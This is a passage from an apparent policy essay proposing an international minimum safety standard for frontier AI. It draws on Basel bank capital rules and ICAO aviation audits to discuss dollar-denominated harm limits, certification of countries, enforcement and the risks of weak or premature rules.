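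Lab A might now want to relax its framework, since Lab B is serving customers that Lab A has to refuse. It could raise its limit to $500 million and start selling to vetted customers again. But it could not raise the limit above $1 billion, however much its rivals relaxed their own frameworks.

A fixed reference date would stop Lab A from arguing, after Lab B's public release, that its own equally capable model added almost nothing. But it wouldn't cap the total. Five labs whose models each added $600 million by helping different attackers would together add $3 billion without any of them exceeding the limit. A regulator could lower the limit for each model as the number of similar models grew.

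Someone also has to check the 40% estimate. If people with false identities pass the vetting and the true figure is 60%, Lab A's first restricted release causes $360 million of harm and exceeds its limit, while Lab B's causes $720 million and stays within the baseline. Such estimates are so uncertain that a regulator would probably want a wide margin, or would use the dollar figure alongside a test that is easier to repeat.

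The two layers can have different penalties. If Lab B kept its model open after the estimate doubled, it would break the baseline. The penalty would have to be large enough, given the chance of detection, to outweigh what the lab gained. If Lab A released its first model publicly, it would break only its own stricter promise. SB 53 punishes such broken promises, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A law with a common minimum could require Lab A only to announce and explain the change, because the $1 billion limit would still protect the public.

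### The precedent of bank capital

Banking regulators have shared a minimum capital standard since 1988. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes standards for how much capital internationally active banks must have to absorb losses. A bank's total capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans and investments more heavily than safe ones. The committee has no legal power over banks, so its members put the standards into their own laws.

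National supervisors then add to the minimum. Under the Basel Committee's *Four key principles* (2019), they should expect banks to operate above the minimum, have the power to require more from a particular bank, and step in before a bank falls below the minimum. The bank's board still sets its own tolerance for risk. Supervisors review how the bank makes decisions but should not manage it themselves. This is close to the division proposed here for AI, except that a bank supervisor can impose the stricter requirements on an unwilling bank.

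*On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) collects the requirements for 29 of the world's most important banks. The minimum is 8% everywhere, but with binding additions the average requirement ranges from 11.56% in Canada to 16.24% in the United Kingdom. The last column of the table shows these averages multiplied by the average share of assets that counts as risk-weighted.

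| Home of the banks | Common minimum | Average binding requirement | Risk-weighted assets as a share of all assets | Capital required per $100 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8% | 16.24% | 26.21% | $4.26 |
| China | 8% | 11.95% | 54.85% | $6.55 |
| Japan | 8% | 11.85% | 27.86% | $3.30 |
| Canada | 8% | 11.56% | 30.90% | $3.57 |

British banks face the highest percentage, but Chinese banks need about 50% more capital than British banks for every $100 of assets, because a larger share of their assets counts as risky. Chinese banks may make riskier loans, but Baudino and colleagues also find signs that some countries measure risk more cautiously than others, partly because they differ in how much they let banks use their own risk models. A $1 billion limit on harm from AI could hide similar differences if each lab estimated for itself how many attackers would use its model.

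Bank regulators use cruder measures as a backstop. One of these, the leverage ratio, ignores risk weights. The largest American banks must also calculate their requirements twice, once with their own models and once by a standard method, and satisfy both. An AI baseline could similarly combine an estimate of harm with a pass-or-fail hacking test, so that a company could not avoid stronger safeguards through optimistic assumptions alone.

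The Basel rules also have graduated consequences. A bank that uses up part of its buffer above the minimum can keep operating but faces limits on dividends. A bank that falls below the minimum counts as failing, and the authorities take over. An AI regulator could similarly require closer monitoring when a model came within, for example, 20% of the limit, and withdraw the model only if it exceeded it.

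Bank supervisors can estimate risk from decades of loan losses, but AI regulators have no comparable record. The Basel Committee has little leverage over a large member that ignores its standards. In 2014 it judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and no penalty followed.

### The precedent of aviation audits

Aviation has a stronger check on governments that don't enforce the common rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for 193 member countries. It audits governments rather than certifying individual airlines. Its auditors examine whether a government has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting safety problems.

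In the audit cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year, and every member had to host at least one. It then moved to continuous monitoring, which takes account of where the risks are and uses its staff better. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, marks ten years of that approach. AI regulators would need continuous monitoring even more, because a country's developers could release several generations of models between audits held years apart.

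Common aviation standards have not produced equal compliance. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* reports that by 2018, almost two decades after audits began, 185 countries scored an average of 66.3% for how effectively they had put the main elements of safety oversight into practice. Countries may likewise sign an AI baseline long before they can enforce it.

Countries that control access to valuable markets impose the penalties for falling short of ICAO standards, because ICAO itself can't ground an airline. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight doesn't meet those standards, it can restrict all of that country's airlines in the United States, even those that are safe. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. China and the EU also tie access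 to ICAO standards.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the aviation model to AI. A new International AI Organization would write minimum standards with national regulators and certify countries that met them. Each country would put the standards into law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would check both the law and its enforcement, much as the Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' efforts against money laundering.

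The paper's example of national rules has licences at three levels. A developer would need a licence to build and release any model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Companies that train large models would need a separate licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The computing threshold dates from 2023, and the paper expects regulators to adjust it as training becomes more efficient.

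Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. In the stricter version of the plan, a country has to adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. International agreements often go unenforced because each country would rather leave the punishment to others. Under the stricter version, punishment is automatic, and a country that wants to spare an offender has to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to negotiate and could unravel if one large market left.

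The main reason given for certifying countries is to protect secrets. International inspectors inside the leading laboratories would learn valuable details of how companies train models, and rival governments might try to obtain them, as some are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would therefore do most of the sensitive work. A smaller country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to inspect its companies. Some knowledge could still leak, because people who write good standards for testing frontier models need to know how the models work.

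In the invented release, the international organisation would check whether Lab B's national regulator could estimate the harm from Lab B's model and act on that estimate. It would not make the estimate itself. If the regulator allowed public access with estimated harm at $1.2 billion, the country could lose its certificate, and every AI company there would then lose foreign customers. Careful companies would have a reason to press their government to deal with Lab B, but they would also suffer for a failure they could not control.

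This threat works best against countries that need foreign markets and chips more than other countries need their AI. The leading developers are mostly in the United States and China. Many governments would hesitate to ban American models on which their own businesses depend, so the plan is weakest where most frontier models come from. China has less reason to comply because it might meet every standard and still get no chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, since exporters also have geopolitical reasons for refusing.

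The paper suggests starting with a small group and expanding. The EU could begin without a new organisation, because it can already keep a model off its market. It could, for example, give faster approval to models from countries whose regulators apply an equivalent baseline, and examine all other models itself. That would reward good national supervision without requiring the EU to ban a whole country's products.

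### When the minimum becomes the norm

Critics can object that companies will treat the baseline as all they can be expected to do. Lab A loses customers to Lab B as long as its limit is stricter, and with the baseline in place it can defend a weaker limit by pointing out that it obeys the law.

Banking offers some support for this worry, because competition puts pressure on what countries add to the common minimum even when the minimum itself doesn't change. Baudino and colleagues note that differences in how far countries exceed the Basel minimum may have added to complaints about an uneven playing field, and several authorities are considering simpler rules. In June 2026 Canada's supervisor lowered a non-binding buffer for the largest banks from 3.5% to 3%, and cut its maximum from 4% to 3%, to let them use their capital more flexibly.

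Still, every country in the study requires well over 8%, and requirements have risen since 2014. Banks also have commercial reasons to exceed the minimum. The Basel Committee points out that most international banks want a high credit rating, and that a bank that falls below the minimum may be breaking the law. AI companies have weaker incentives of this kind because customers can't easily judge a model's safety. Published results from a common test would help large customers and insurers reward companies that do better.

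The more reliable remedy is to let regulators require more of particular companies, as bank supervisors do. An AI company that had repeatedly lost control of its agents could face a limit of $500 million instead of $1 billion. Another reply to the objection is that four leading developers have already weakened their commitments to pause without a baseline, and there is no minimum to limit how much further they can go.

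### Agreement on the weakest standard

Negotiators may get every country and company to agree only by choosing a level that none of them finds demanding. For example, the proposed threshold for automated research follows the most permissive of three companies. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the biological threshold they sketch. It would apply to attacks far larger than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition, because the companies wrote their own thresholds with mass-casualty attacks in mind.

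A weak minimum can still improve the conduct of companies without a safety framework, such as Mistral and Z.ai. Even if they only had to run one common hacking test and report the result, the public would learn something new about them. Countries can also tighten an agreement later. Basel III kept the 8% total capital requirement from 1988 but raised the part that banks must hold as common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2% to 4.5%.

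The main danger is that a weak international rule replaces stronger national ones. An agreement should therefore state that countries may set stricter rules, as many do in aviation by adding their own safety requirements to ICAO's. Starting with a small group of countries also helps, because they can set a demanding standard and require later members to meet it. But a small group has less legitimacy, because countries that had no part in writing the rules may see them as a way to protect the founders' companies.

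### Rules that come too early

The first Basel standard gave nearly all loans to companies the same risk weight, so a bank needed no more capital for a loan to a shaky business than to a sound one. Some banks responded by making riskier loans, which paid more. The committee did not replace this method until 2004. It issued its next major revision in 2010, and countries had still not finished putting it into effect in July 2026.

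An AI test can go out of date in months. A law that named the 32-step simulated attack as its only cyber threshold would soon have stopped distinguishing between the leading models. Companies would also learn to prepare for that test, and might stop looking for dangers it did not cover.

Anthropic recommends asking developers for strong arguments instead of fixed tests, which leaves room for better methods. But it admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is, so it proposes that third parties judge the arguments and that countries use similar standards of evidence.

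Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by putting the duty and the limit on harm in the law, and the tests in a technical document that experts review every few months. When the experts replace a test, companies could run the old and new versions together for one round, so that no one mistakes the effect of a new test for a change in the models. Stricter company frameworks let regulators see how a new threshold works before imposing it on everyone. For biological weapons, the technical document could at first require a study of a set size and a published result, and add a numerical limit once researchers know how to interpret one.

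Delaying an international baseline until methods mature would leave each lab using its own immature methods, and outsiders would have no good way to compare the results.

### Developers and models out of reach

A laboratory in a country outside the agreement could release a model that the baseline forbids. Import bans would have limited effect, because people can download a foreign model or use it over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators can watch the data centres that supply it. Running a finished model takes far less, so many more people could run a copy than could train the original.

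Downloadable models from developers inside the agreement are easier to deal with, because the rules apply before release. In the cyber proposal, publishing a model's weights doubles the expected harm compared with open online access. By that estimate, the $600 million model would add $1.2 billion a year in expected harm as a download. That exceeds the $1 billion limit, so Lab B could offer the model to the public online but could not publish the weights. The same limit applies to open and closed developers alike. However, a regulator would need much better evidence for the doubling before using it to ban a download.

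In the hypothetical release, the estimate doubled after the model was in use. Lab B could respond by ending public access, but a developer that had published the weights of a weaker model, estimated at $450 million as a download, could not withdraw them if the estimate rose to $1.5 billion. A baseline could therefore require a wider safety margin for downloadable models than for those a company can withdraw.

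If an outside lab releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the labs inside the agreement will ask to relax theirs. If each lab could decide that an outside model had made its safeguards pointless, the baseline would have the same weakness as a competitor clause. The regulator should make that decision, publish its evidence, and relax only the safeguards against the ability that the outside model has made widely available. Every lab would still have to contain its own agents.
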